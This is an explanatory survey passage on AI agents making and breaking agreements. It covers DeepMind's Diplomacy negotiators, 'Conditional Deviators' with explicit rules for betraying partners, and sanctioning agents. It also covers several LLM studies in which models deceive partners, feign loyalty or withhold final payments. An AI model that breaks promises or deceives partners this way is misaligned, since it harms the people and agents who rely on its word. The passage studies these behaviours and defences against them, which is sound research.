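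In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), Wyse, Bustos and colleagues had pairs of models cross a board of coloured tiles, paying a chip of the right colour for each move. A model could promise to pay for its partner's later moves but then refuse or run out of chips. A promise broken for lack of chips was not necessarily a lie, but it hurt the partner as much as a refusal. Promises failed 32 percent of the time on average, ranging from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for a small Qwen model.

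Contracts that automatically transferred the chips raised the two players' combined reward from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with a contract written as code, and 46 percent with a contract written in ordinary English and interpreted by a judging model. The models seemed to rely too heavily on the English contracts and stopped making the extra trades they still needed.

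More capable models also break contracts when nothing stops them. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had models carry out supply contracts over 11 simulated weeks with a partner that complied as long as they did. The models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment after it had received all the goods. Forbidding the models to break contracts, or telling them that they would deal with the partner again, cut the rates to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent.

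An automated analysis of the models' reasoning classified about 94 percent of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56 percent of the suppliers', who had to cope with spoiled ingredients and changing prices. Even the deliberate breaches are not clearly deception, because the researchers wrote the contracts for this test. The models had not negotiated the promises they broke, so the results don't show whether a model would sign a contract it already planned to break.

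## Diplomacy agents that kept binding agreements

Hughes and colleagues' agents learned through practice which contracts to sign. For their Diplomacy study, Kramár and colleagues started with agents that already played well and gave them a fixed procedure for working out which agreements would help them win. In the first half of the study, the agents could not break an agreement once they had made it.

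### The silent agents underneath

The agents' skill at moving units came from an earlier DeepMind project. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) wanted to improve on DipNet, a network that had learned to imitate moves from about 150,000 human games. DipNet's designers had tried a standard form of reinforcement learning, but it hardly helped. Anthony and colleagues had no more success with the same method on their own version of the network.

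Their solution was Sampled Best Response, the procedure of sampling and simulation by which the agents pick their moves. For an agent playing France, a candidate move is a complete set of orders for all of France's units, and the agent tests it against several sampled sets of orders for the other six players. The score of a candidate c is France's average estimated chance of winning from the resulting positions:

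Q(c) = (1/M) × Σ V(T(s, c, b_m))

Here, s is the current position, b_m is one of the M sampled sets of the other players' orders, T stands for the rules of the game, which determine the next position, and V is the estimated chance of winning. The agent plays the candidate with the highest score.

For example, suppose France is choosing between an attack and a defence and samples three possible replies. The attack leads to winning chances of 0.22, 0.10 and 0.19, which average 0.17. The defence leads to 0.15, 0.16 and 0.14, which average 0.15, so France attacks. The agent tests both candidates against the same three replies. If it sampled new replies for each, the attack might look better only because it happened to face weaker replies.

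Facebook's rollouts ran to the end of a conversation. A Diplomacy game is too long to simulate to the end, so the DeepMind agents simulate one turn and use the value function to estimate the outcome from there.

Anthony and colleagues also used Sampled Best Response for training. Starting from networks that imitated people, they generated many games in which it chose the moves, then trained the networks to predict those moves and the results of the games. The improved networks supplied better candidate moves for the next round of games. In the most successful variant, the agent chose its moves in response to randomly selected earlier versions of itself. Agents that respond only to the latest version can cycle through strategies, each of which beats the last but loses to an older one.

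The training produced agents that outperformed DipNet. In a game of seven equally good players, each should win 14.3 percent of the time. A single DipNet agent playing against six of the new agents scored 0.8 percent, while one of the new agents scored 19.4 percent against six copies of DipNet. The new agents still had serious weaknesses. Anthony and colleagues built opponents specifically to exploit them, and the strongest won 48 percent of its games against six copies of its target.

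Later in 2020, another group reached human level at silent Diplomacy with an agent that relied more heavily on search. According to *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), an expert could not exploit the agent even over repeated games. Kramár and colleagues used DeepMind's own agents instead, though their negotiation methods would work with other policies and value functions. Their experiments do not measure how well the agents would play against people.

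### What a contract does

Kramár and colleagues define a contract between players i and j as a pair

D = (R_i, R_j)

where R_i is the set of moves that player i may still make next turn, and R_j is the same for player j. Each is a subset of the player's legal moves, and any legal move outside it violates the contract.

In an example from Bachrach and Kramár, a contract forbids Red to move its unit from Ruhr to Burgundy and requires it to move another from Piedmont to Marseilles. In return, Green must move its unit from Brest to Gascony. The players can order their remaining units freely. A stricter contract could fix the orders for all of both players' units.

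To make an agent obey a contract, the program sets the probability of every forbidden move to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1 again:

π_R(a) = π(a) / (total probability of all moves in R), if a is in R

π_R(a) = 0, if a is not in R

Here π(a) is the probability the ordinary policy gives to move a, and π_R(a) is its probability under the contract. Suppose Red's policy gives a probability of 0.5 to a move that includes the attack on Burgundy, and 0.3 and 0.2 to two moves the contract allows. Under the contract, the three probabilities become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The network doesn't change, so the researchers can impose any contract without retraining the agent.

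If a contract leaves the agent several moves, it chooses among them with Sampled Best Response. It draws its own candidates from its restricted policy and its partner's replies from the partner's restricted policy. The contract therefore changes what the agent expects as well as what it may do. If the contract bars Green from attacking next turn, none of Red's simulations will include an attack by Green, and Red may find that it can safely send a defending unit elsewhere.

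Kramár and colleagues call agents that follow these rules Baseline Negotiators. They tested these agents under two protocols, or sets of rules for reaching an agreement.

### Offering peace

The Mutual Proposal protocol allows only one possible contract between any two players in a given position. Each player decides which of the others to propose a contract to, and two players have a contract only if both propose it.

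The experiments used a peace contract. A player at peace with Germany, for example, may not move into a province that a German unit occupies, may not enter or stay in a supply centre that Germany owns, and may not help anyone else do these things. The contract doesn't require the player to help Germany. A player that makes peace with several others in the same turn may make only moves that all of its contracts allow.

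An agent uses a method called Restriction Simulation Sampling to decide whether to propose peace. It simulates the next turn several times with no contract and averages its estimated chances of winning. Then, in the same simulations, it replaces only the moves that would violate the peace, drawing new ones from policies restricted to moves the peace allows. It proposes peace if its average chance of winning is higher with the peace than without it.

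The following invented example shows France considering peace with Germany.

| Simulation | France's chance without peace | France's chance with peace | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | Nothing, since neither attacked the other |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | Germany no longer attacks France |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.15 | France no longer attacks Germany |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Nothing, since neither attacked the other |
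| Average | 0.15 | 0.16 | |

France gains more from being safe than it loses by giving up its attack, so it proposes peace. Because the other five players make the same moves in both columns, the difference between the averages comes only from the contract. With new simulations for each column, a difference as small as 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

France can propose peace without predicting whether Germany will accept, because if Germany makes no matching proposal, both players remain free and France loses nothing. Germany does the same calculation for itself, so the two make peace only when both expect to benefit.

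The method considers each contract separately and assumes that nobody will sign any others. This could lead an agent to sign too many. France might benefit from peace with Germany, Italy or England individually, but if it makes peace with all three, it may have nowhere left to expand.

### Agreeing on every move

The Propose-Choose protocol allows much more detailed cooperation because its contracts specify what every unit on both sides will do next turn. One player can promise to support the other's attack, for example. In the first stage, each player may propose one contract to each of the other six. In the second, each player chooses one of the contracts, up to twelve, that it has proposed or received. Two players have a contract only if they choose the same one.

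If France and Germany propose different contracts to each other, they could fail to agree because each chooses its own. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues let a player indicate that it would accept either contract. If both players do this but prefer different contracts, the program picks one at random.

Each player can have only one contract per turn, so at least one of the seven is always left without a partner. Players therefore compete for partners, and a player that proposes a contract mostly for its own benefit is likely to lose the partner to someone with a better offer. Players can also end up without a contract because their choices don't match. If Austria chooses a contract with Italy, Italy chooses one with Russia and Russia chooses one with Austria, none of them gets an agreement.

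The agents find contracts with a method called Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling. There are far too many pairs of moves to check them all, so an agent first draws up a shortlist. It samples moves for itself and for a possible partner, and ranks them by a score that combines the interests of both:

own chance of winning + β × (own no-deal chance / partner's no-deal chance) × partner's chance of winning

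The no-deal chances are what the two players could expect if each chose the best move for itself. β, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much weight the partner's interests get. The fraction puts the two players on a similar scale, since otherwise a weak partner's interests would hardly affect the ranking.

Suppose France's chance of winning without a deal is 0.15, Germany's is 0.10, and β is 0.5. A French move that would give France a 0.16 chance and Germany 0.12 scores 0.16 + 0.5 × (0.15 / 0.10) × 0.12 = 0.25. Another that would give France 0.18 and Germany 0.08 scores 0.24. The first move ranks higher, even though the second would give France a better chance of winning.

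The agent keeps the best few moves for each partner and treats every combination of them as a possible contract. If it keeps ten moves each for France and Germany, it has 100 contracts to consider. It simulates each one against sampled moves by the other five players to estimate both partners' chances of winning, then decides which one to propose.

### Splitting the benefit

To compare contracts, the agents use the Nash bargaining solution, a rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It multiplies the two players' gains over what they would get without a deal:

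score = (d₁ − d₁⁰)⁺ × (d₂ − d₂⁰)⁺

Here d₁ and d₂ are the players' chances of winning with the contract, and d₁⁰ and d₂⁰ are their chances without it. The plus signs mean that a negative gain counts as zero. Without them, a contract that hurt both players would get a positive score, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

Suppose again that France and Germany are negotiating, with no-deal chances of 0.15 and 0.10. One contract would raise these to 0.20 and 0.13, for a score of 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015. A second would raise them to 0.24 and 0.11, for a score of 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009. The rule selects the first contract, even though the chances under the second have a larger sum, 0.35 compared with 0.33. Germany gains so little from the second contract that almost any rival offer could tempt it away.

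Nash proved that his rule is the only one with four properties. It never picks a contract if another would be better for both players. It treats the players alike if their positions are alike. Its choice does not depend on the units used to measure each player's benefits. Its choice also stays the same if a contract it would not have chosen is removed. If we changed Germany's units in the example by doubling all its numbers, both scores would double and the rule would still choose the first contract, whereas a rule that added up the gains would start to favour Germany.

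These properties hold when agents apply the rule to every possible contract. DeepMind's agents apply it only to a small sample, and their estimates of the chances are uncertain, so they can miss a contract that would have been better for both sides.

### What a player could get elsewhere

The score depends on what would happen without a deal. The simplest estimate assumes that both players would then act alone, but if Germany turns down France, it may sign with Russia instead. Negotiators call this outside option a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". It is hard to estimate because Germany's deal with Russia depends on what Russia could get from other players, which in turn depends on their own alternatives.

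Kramár and colleagues adapted a method from economics. Bayati, Borgs and colleagues (2010), in *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks*, model traders who can each make a deal with only one neighbour. In one example, a trader can share $2 with one neighbour or $1 with another. The second neighbour has no other options and would give up nearly the whole dollar to get a deal, so the trader's outside option is worth $1. The first neighbour has no outside option, so the $2 deal is worth $1 more than the two would get in total without it. They split this extra dollar equally, which leaves the trader with $1.50 and the neighbour with $0.50.

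In larger networks, the traders reach such a result gradually. Each one estimates its best alternative to every possible deal and makes offers based on these estimates. The offers then change everyone's alternatives, and the traders revise their estimates:

new estimate = (1 − κ) × old estimate + κ × best current offer from anyone else

The number κ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the estimates change. If traders adopt each new figure immediately, they may all switch partners at once, then all switch back, and never settle.

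DeepMind's agents run a similar process internally before making proposals. An agent works out which contract each pair of players would sign, given its current estimates of their no-deal chances. It then raises its estimate for any player who could do better with someone else, and repeats the calculation.

Suppose the agent finds that Germany could reach 0.12 by signing with Russia. With κ at 0.5, Germany's no-deal chance rises from 0.10 to 0.11 in the first round, then to 0.115, and approaches 0.12. This changes the best contract for France to propose. The table adds a third contract to the two above and keeps France's no-deal chance at 0.15.

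| Contract | France's chance | Germany's chance | Score if Germany's no-deal chance is 0.10 | Score if it is 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Second | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.0009 | 0 |
| Third | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.0010 | 0.0006 |

Once Germany can make a deal with Russia instead, France does best to propose the third contract, which is more generous to Germany. The second contract drops to zero because Germany would be better off with Russia.

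Bayati and colleagues proved that their process converges quickly whenever a balanced set of deals exists, but the proof does not automatically apply to Diplomacy. Their traders can split a sum of money in any proportion, while Diplomacy players choose from a limited list of moves, and any contract between two of them also affects the other five. Even in the simpler model, some networks have no stable set of deals, because some pair would always both gain by leaving their current partners.

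When the process ends, the agent proposes to each possible partner the contract with the highest Nash score. In the second stage, it scores the contracts it has received and those it proposed, and finds the one with the highest Nash score for each partner. It then picks the partner whose contract gives the agent itself the greatest advantage.

### How much negotiation helped

Kramár and colleagues tested the agents in games with one to six Baseline Negotiators and filled the remaining seats with silent agents. They ran 10,000 games for each setting. All the agents used the same policy and chose their moves with Sampled Best Response unless a contract dictated them, so the intended difference between the two groups was the ability to make contracts.

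The negotiators won more often than the silent agents under both protocols, and their advantage grew as more players could negotiate. At most, they won 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose and 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. A single negotiator among six silent agents has nobody to make agreements with, so it should do no better than the others.

Most of the difference in these ratios comes from the silent agents' losses, not from negotiators winning far more games than they would have in silence. If the highest ratios come from games with six negotiators and one silent agent, and the seven win rates add up to 100 percent, the individual win rates would be as follows.

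| Protocol | Win-rate ratio | Each negotiator | The silent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual Proposal | 1.56 | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| Propose-Choose | 2.49 | 15.6% | 6.3% |

Seven identical agents would each win 14.3 percent of the games. Under Propose-Choose, the silent agent loses more than half of that share, but the six negotiators split those wins, so each gains only 1.3 percentage points. As in the chip-trading game that Hughes and colleagues studied, contracts do not create additional wins.

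With 10,000 games per setting, the results are unlikely to be due to luck. A win rate of 6.3 percent would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point.

The reason Propose-Choose did so much better is less clear. Its contracts let players coordinate attacks, while a peace contract only prevents them from fighting each other. But the two protocols also used different algorithms, and the researchers tested each with only one type of contract. They note that a different type of contract might have made the agents stronger under Mutual Proposal, so the results don't show that the Propose-Choose protocol is better in itself.

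The silent agents had other disadvantages besides being unable to sign contracts. They predicted other players' moves from the ordinary policy, which takes no account of contracts, so they would often have failed to predict a coordinated attack. If six negotiators all made peace with one another, the silent agent would be the only player they could attack. A silent agent trained against negotiators might have learned to defend itself better, but the networks in this study stayed frozen.

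Extra computation may also explain some of the negotiators' advantage. Negotiators run many simulations to find contracts, and under Propose-Choose these simulations also help select their moves. Giving silent agents more candidates and simulations would test this. Computation seems unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because under Mutual Proposal negotiators use the extra simulations only to decide whether to offer peace, and they still did much better than silent agents.

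### Limits of the agreements

The agents negotiated under favourable conditions. All the players could see the whole board, and they all used the same networks, so when France estimated what a contract was worth to Germany, it used the same value function as Germany. Facebook's bargainers, by contrast, had to guess their partners' hidden values. A Diplomacy agent would face a similar difficulty with human partners, who may judge a position differently. Kramár and colleagues did not train their agents to keep playing like people after the initial imitation stage, and they acknowledge that strong AI play may differ from human play.

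Without natural language, the agents also can't discuss their reasons. Each contract covers only one turn and two players, so France can't promise to help Germany this year in return for help next year, or join a formal alliance of three. It may cooperate with the same partner for many turns, but only if the two agree each turn on a new contract that benefits both immediately, judged by the position after the next move.

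The agents judge positions using networks trained on games without communication, which Kramár and colleagues list as a limitation. The value function learned how often players won from a given position when nobody could make contracts. A position that depends on a neighbour's continued cooperation may be worth much more to a player who can sign a contract with that neighbour every turn. The researchers suggest that agents could become stronger if they were trained on moves and negotiation together.

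Researchers still don't know how best to value an unfinished series of deals. In *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) designed games in which pairs of players take turns making commitments that last until the end, when everyone receives their points. They compared several ways of valuing a partial set of commitments. One counted only what the commitments had achieved so far, another assumed that a player's favourable goals would be met anyway, and a third allowed for harm that others might credibly do. None worked best in every kind of game. DeepMind's one-turn contracts avoid tying agents to a bad bargain, but the agents' value function is still based on the assumption that everyone will stay silent in future turns.

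Baseline Negotiators can't break a contract, which is the most important restriction for the study of honesty. Once France has signed, its program gives forbidden moves a probability of zero, so it keeps the agreement however much it could gain by attacking. Its partner doesn't need to judge whether France is trustworthy. The experiment therefore shows that these agents could find useful agreements and coordinate their moves, but it didn't test whether they would be honest if they had a choice. The rules of Diplomacy give players that choice, and Kramár and colleagues went on to test agents that could sign a contract and then ignore it.

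## Diplomacy agents that broke agreements, and agents that punished them

DeepMind's Diplomacy study introduced sanctions in its second set of experiments. In the first set, no player could break a contract, so there was nothing to punish. Kramár and colleagues then lifted this restriction for some players, called deviators, which can sign a contract and then make any legal move. Their opponents still keep every contract. The second set measures how these opponents fare against deviators, both with and without a way to punish them.

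### Two ways to break a contract

Both kinds of deviator negotiate like Baseline Negotiators and differ only in how they choose their moves.

| Agent | Moves it considers after signing | What it expects its partner to do |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Only those the contract allows | Keep the contract |
| Simple Deviator | Any legal move | Play as if there were no contract |
| Conditional Deviator | Any legal move | Keep the contract |

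The Simple Deviator chooses its moves as if it had made no agreements. This leaves it free to attack a partner, but it also fails to take advantage of the partner's promise. For example, if it plays France and has made peace with Germany, it still simulates German attacks and may leave a unit at home to guard against them.

The Conditional Deviator takes advantage of the promise. It simulates the next turn on the assumption that its partners will comply, and looks for two moves, the best of any kind and the best that keeps all its contracts. It then calculates:

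gain from breaking = Q(best move of any kind) − Q(best move that keeps its contracts)

Here Q is the agent's average estimated chance of winning after the next turn. The agent breaks the contract if the gain is positive, even if it is only 0.001. Suppose Germany has promised peace and left Munich empty. If France's best peaceful move gives it a 0.19 chance of winning and taking Munich gives it 0.21, France attacks.

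This calculation ignores how breaking a promise may hurt the player later. The value function evaluates only the board, so it gives a position the same value whether or not Germany will ever deal with France again. This omission does no harm against Baseline Negotiators, because they keep signing contracts with a player no matter how often it has cheated them.

Some breaches may not hurt the partner. Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract between France and Germany fixes the order for every unit on both sides, so France breaks it if it changes the order of even one fleet far from Germany. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, France breaks a peace contract only if it moves against Germany or helps another power do so. A count of breaches therefore measures different things under the two protocols.

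These results show how much an agent could gain by breaking agreements with players who always trust it. Because the researchers wrote the rules for both deviators by hand, the results can't show that reward taught an agent to deceive, which was the claim about Facebook's bargainers.

### What breaking contracts was worth

Kramár and colleagues played 10,000 games for each number of deviators from one to six, with Baseline Negotiators in the other seats. They plot the win-rate ratio for each number of deviators under each protocol. They report that the Simple Deviator significantly outperformed the Baseline Negotiators and that the Conditional Deviator won two or three times as often as the Baseline Negotiators.

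The paper's introduction seems to give the higher figure to the wrong agent. It reports that even deviators using "simple algorithms" won almost three times as often as players that never broke a contract, but that figure probably belongs to the Conditional Deviator. Bachrach and Kramár write that both hand-written deviators beat the Baseline Negotiators, "the Conditional Deviators overwhelmingly so". The introduction most likely uses "simple" for both of them, in contrast to the tuned deviator that the researchers built later. It also reports that "simple deviators" lose when most players punish them, although that experiment used Conditional Deviators.

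A deviator that wins three times as often as an honest player gains much more when most of the other players are honest than when most of them also deviate. At that ratio, one deviator among six honest players would win 33.3 percent of games and each honest player would win 11.1 percent, compared with 14.3 percent each if all seven were equal. Six deviators playing against one honest player would win 15.8 percent each, and the honest player would win 5.3 percent.

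The Conditional Deviator's advantage over the Baseline Negotiator seems to come mainly from its freedom to break contracts, since both agents expect their partners to comply. The Simple Deviator has the same freedom but doesn't exploit its partner's compliance, which probably explains why it does less well.

Part of the Conditional Deviator's advantage may come from searching a second time rather than from betraying its partner. Under Propose-Choose, a Baseline Negotiator plays the agreed move without searching further. A Conditional Deviator searches again, knowing exactly what its partner will do, and may find a better move than the agreed one. Testing an agent that could use this second search only to find moves harmless to its partner would show how much of the gain came at the partner's expense.

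### Shunning and sanctioning

Kramár and colleagues built two kinds of agent to defend against deviators. Each behaves like a Baseline Negotiator until a player breaks a contract with it, then changes its behaviour towards that player for the rest of the game. Neither reacts when a player breaks a contract with somebody else, so a deviator that has cheated only Germany can still deal normally with Italy.

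The Binary Negotiator makes no further contracts with the player that cheated it. It never again offers that player peace under Mutual Proposal, or chooses a contract involving that player under Propose-Choose. It makes no special effort to attack the cheat, and Bachrach and Kramár call this shunning "a mild reaction".

The Sanctioning Agent tries to make the cheat lose. A Baseline Negotiator i ranks its moves by V_i, its own estimated chance of winning. After player j has broken a contract with it, a Sanctioning Agent ranks them by:

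V_i − αV_j

The number α sets how much weight the agent gives to harming the deviator. At α = 0 it doesn't punish at all, and at very high values it would sacrifice its own chances to make the deviator lose. The researchers set α to 1, so the agent values lowering the deviator's chance by one percentage point as much as raising its own by one.

Suppose Germany has broken a contract with France, and France can either capture a neutral supply centre or attack Germany.

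| France's move | France's chance | Germany's chance | Score with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the neutral centre | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Attack Germany | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

A Baseline Negotiator playing France would take the neutral centre. The Sanctioning Agent attacks Germany instead, giving up 0.03 of its own chance of winning to reduce Germany's by 0.10. It would do the same for any α above 0.3. Since the seven players' chances add up to 1, the other five gain a total of 0.13 without taking part in the punishment.

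If several players have cheated a Sanctioning Agent, it subtracts all their chances of winning from its score. It also uses this modified score when deciding whether to offer peace and which contract to choose, but not when proposing contracts under Propose-Choose. It never breaks its own contracts, even to punish another player.

### What the punishments achieved

In the next games, one to six Conditional Deviators played against either Binary Negotiators or Sanctioning Agents. Kramár and colleagues reported that Binary Negotiators either outperformed the deviators or gave them a much smaller advantage than Baseline Negotiators had. The deviators could still outperform Binary Negotiators when there were only a few of them.

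Sanctions worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators (at least four of the seven players), the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents. These defences don't weaken an agent's play when everyone is honest, because both kinds of agent then play exactly like Baseline Negotiators and keep the benefits of contracts.

The scoring formula suggests one reason that sanctions need a majority. Suppose a lone Sanctioning Agent faces six deviators and all six have cheated it. Its score is then its own chance minus everyone else's, and since the chances add up to 1, this equals:

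V_i − (1 − V_i) = 2V_i − 1

This ranks moves in the same order as V_i alone, so an agent that tries to punish everybody equally chooses moves as if it were punishing nobody. But when one deviator has cheated six Sanctioning Agents, all six try to lower the same player's chance.

A Conditional Deviator cannot learn from punishment, so it keeps breaking contracts whenever that looks better for the next turn, and it loses. This shows that sanctions can make constant cheating a poor strategy. To test whether sanctions also lead an agent to keep its agreements, the researchers needed a deviator that could adjust its behavior, and they later tuned one against Sanctioning Agents.

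### Conditions that made enforcement work

Sanctioning Agents had several advantages that punishers elsewhere often lack. Most basically, they saw every breach immediately, because Diplomacy makes all orders public at the end of the turn. Outside games, people can often check only part of what they are told. For example, a customer can see whether a parcel has arrived but may never learn whether the seller really had another buyer waiting.

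The contracts were also exact, so a program could check a partner's orders against the list of permitted moves and get a definite answer. DeepMind's agents could punish permanently because they never mistook an honest partner for a cheat. If a punisher wrongly detected a breach in 1 percent of turns, it would have about a 40 percent chance of turning on an honest partner within 50 turns, and the two would be enemies from then on.

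Deviators also couldn't escape, because the players stayed in the same game under the same identities and the injured player kept punishing until the end. Cheating is much less risky for an agent that can change its name or that waits until the last moment, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it withheld final payments in the supply-contract tests.

Finally, the agents punished because the researchers had programmed them to. In the example above, France would have done better by taking the neutral centre. An agent that maximizes only its own chance of winning has no reason to retaliate in that position, and an agent that chooses whether to punish may leave it to another player.

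Software can reproduce some of these conditions. A trading platform that records every transaction and checks deliveries automatically would make breaches visible and allow exact contracts. Both are much harder to achieve when agents negotiate in ordinary language.

### Detecting lies in ordinary language

People playing Diplomacy make promises in conversation, and many of their lies have nothing to do with a specific move. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, studied 17,289 messages from 12 human games. The players had marked 842 of their own messages, about 5 percent, as lies. The researchers sorted these by keywords and found that only 286 involved deceptive moves. In others, players feigned loyalty, gave false excuses or withheld information.

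The researchers built a detector for offers that sound too good to be true. It first translates a message into a formal proposal, which states what the sender wants the recipient to do and what the sender promises in return. It then uses Cicero's value function to calculate three quantities:

bait = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j)

switch = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j)

edge = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j)

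Player j is the sender and player i the recipient. The proposed moves are â_i and â_j, while a_i is what the recipient would otherwise do and a_j is what the sender might do instead of keeping the promise. The function u gives a player's expected reward.

Suppose Italy asks France to move an army away from the Italian border and promises to attack Germany. If Italy keeps its promise, France's chance of winning is 0.20 if it agrees and 0.15 if it doesn't, so the bait is 0.05. If France agrees and Italy attacks France instead, France's chance falls from 0.20 to 0.08, so the switch is 0.12. Italy's chance of winning after that attack is 0.22 if France has moved its army and 0.16 if it hasn't, so the edge is 0.06. All three are positive, so the offer is attractive to France, dangerous to accept, and useful to Italy if it is lying. A small neural network uses these numbers and the wording of the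 message to classify whether it should be flagged.

The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies. They also gave the task to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, along with the board state and Cicero's prediction of the sender's orders.

| Method | Lies caught | Share of flagged messages that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 23.8% | 95.0% |
| Detector, with corrected proposals | 30.0% | 96.0% |
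| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 9.5% |

The detector flagged only one honest message, but it missed 61 of the 80 lies. Forty-one of the missed lies contained no explicit proposal to evaluate. The researchers corrected the formal translations of the other 20 by hand, which raised the share of lies caught to 30 percent.

Wongkamjan and colleagues designed the detector to warn people before they write their orders, which is harder than checking afterwards whether a promise was kept. A Sanctioning Agent can wait to see whether Italy attacks. But waiting doesn't expose false excuses or feigned loyalty, and the detector mostly misses these too, because it needs a proposed move to evaluate.

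The language model made the opposite error, flagging 45.5 percent of all messages, including 412 of the 920 honest ones. If these errors were independent, an agent that punished every flagged message would have a 95 percent chance of punishing an honest partner within five messages. Larger models would probably do better, but even a fairly low rate of false alarms is dangerous when the punishment is permanent.

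Judging whether a player kept a promise can be difficult even after the orders are public. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had language models play full-press Diplomacy without any special training. One copy of GPT-4o picked out a player's promises, and another compared them with that player's next orders. By this measure, the four models they tracked broke between 35.2 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2 percent (Kimi K2) of their promises. In a check on 50 messages, three GPT-4o judges that differed only in their randomness settings agreed 84 percent of the time. After correcting for chance, their agreement was 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

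The models broke between 66 and 76 percent of their promises of support but only 10 to 30 percent of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models understood which promises would limit them most. A more innocent explanation is that support orders are hard to write. The same researchers report that untrained models rarely used these orders and often got them wrong. A player that intends to help but writes an invalid order breaks its promise without lying, and an agent that strictly punishes broken promises would treat this as a betrayal.

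### Punishment among language models

Experiments with language models also suggest that punishment does not reliably produce cooperation when agents must decide for themselves whom to punish and how to respond. Researchers often study this with the public goods game, in which each player decides how many tokens to put in a common pool, which is multiplied and divided equally among all players. Each player does best by keeping its own tokens while the others contribute. In human groups, contributions rise when players can pay to punish one another.

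*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that punishment instead backfired in four of the nine models for which it could compare games with and without punishment. The models that punished most were also those whose contributions collapsed furthest, with a correlation of −0.84. This correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison because it doesn't establish that punishment caused the collapse, since a group with more freeloaders also has more to punish.

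*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that punishment didn't increase cooperation at any model size it tested. One model, with 32 billion parameters, punished players who contributed little, so poor targeting can't fully explain the result. To increase cooperation, punishment also has to change what the punished player does next. DeepMind's sanctions didn't have to change behaviour to succeed against Conditional Deviators, because weakening a rival in Diplomacy is useful in itself.

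Language models may also punish less when nobody is watching. In simulations from *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), 64.8 percent of agents punished another player's selfishness when others could see them do it, compared with 48.9 percent in private. A Sanctioning Agent is programmed to retaliate whether or not others are watching.

### Trust and reputation without built-in sanctions

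Agents sometimes keep their word more often just because they meet again and remember what happened. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group, and then made its actual move. Afterwards, the agents saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. The rules included no separate penalty for a false announcement.

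How often the models broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6 percent of its announcements in one game and 10.2 percent in another. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke almost all of theirs in the first round but fewer than one in ten by the last rounds. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice, the share GPT-5.2 broke rose over time from 10 percent to more than 33 percent.

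An agent can become more honest without becoming more generous if it stops promising to contribute its tokens and openly says that it will keep them. An agent can also help the group by breaking its announcements. In a game where diners split a bill equally, Llama's agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. They broke 98.4 percent of their announcements, and an agent that punished every breach would have punished them.

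The agents' written plans suggest that these breaches were often deliberate. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90 percent of the breaches matched a private plan to announce one move and make another. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment by some of the same researchers, found less evidence of intent. Nine models played single rounds in which the researchers assigned the promises. The models broke 56.6 percent of them, and most models usually did so without acknowledging in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The difference may come from the design, since the repeated games required agents to write down both the move they planned and the one they would announce.

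Kramár and colleagues suggest that reputation could help where sanctions within a single game are not enough, because a player that cheated in one game would find fewer partners in the next. So far, language models have not responded very well to records of past behavior. Tewolde and colleagues had models play social dilemmas with a new partner each round and showed them how that partner had behaved before. On the study's scale of cooperation from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.32, compared with 0.59 when they kept the same partner. When the record also covered how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, the average fell to 0.23.

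The models used these records to punish defection but not to reward cooperation. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. A good reputation therefore gained an agent little. Letting a neutral mediator choose moves for any players who delegated to it worked much better, with an average of 0.70.

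Reputation can also change how agents deceive without making them more honest overall. In the survival game of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents announced their next moves, and 44 percent of these announcements were false when the agents had no permission to lie, compared with 65 percent when they did. When the agents could remember how their neighbours had behaved, they were less likely to attack after promising peace, but the overall rate of deception hardly changed. Most of their false statements were bluffs and diversions rather than broken promises of peace. A Sanctioning Agent would ignore such bluffs and diversions because it reacts only to moves that break a contract.

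## An agent tuned to break agreements at the best moment

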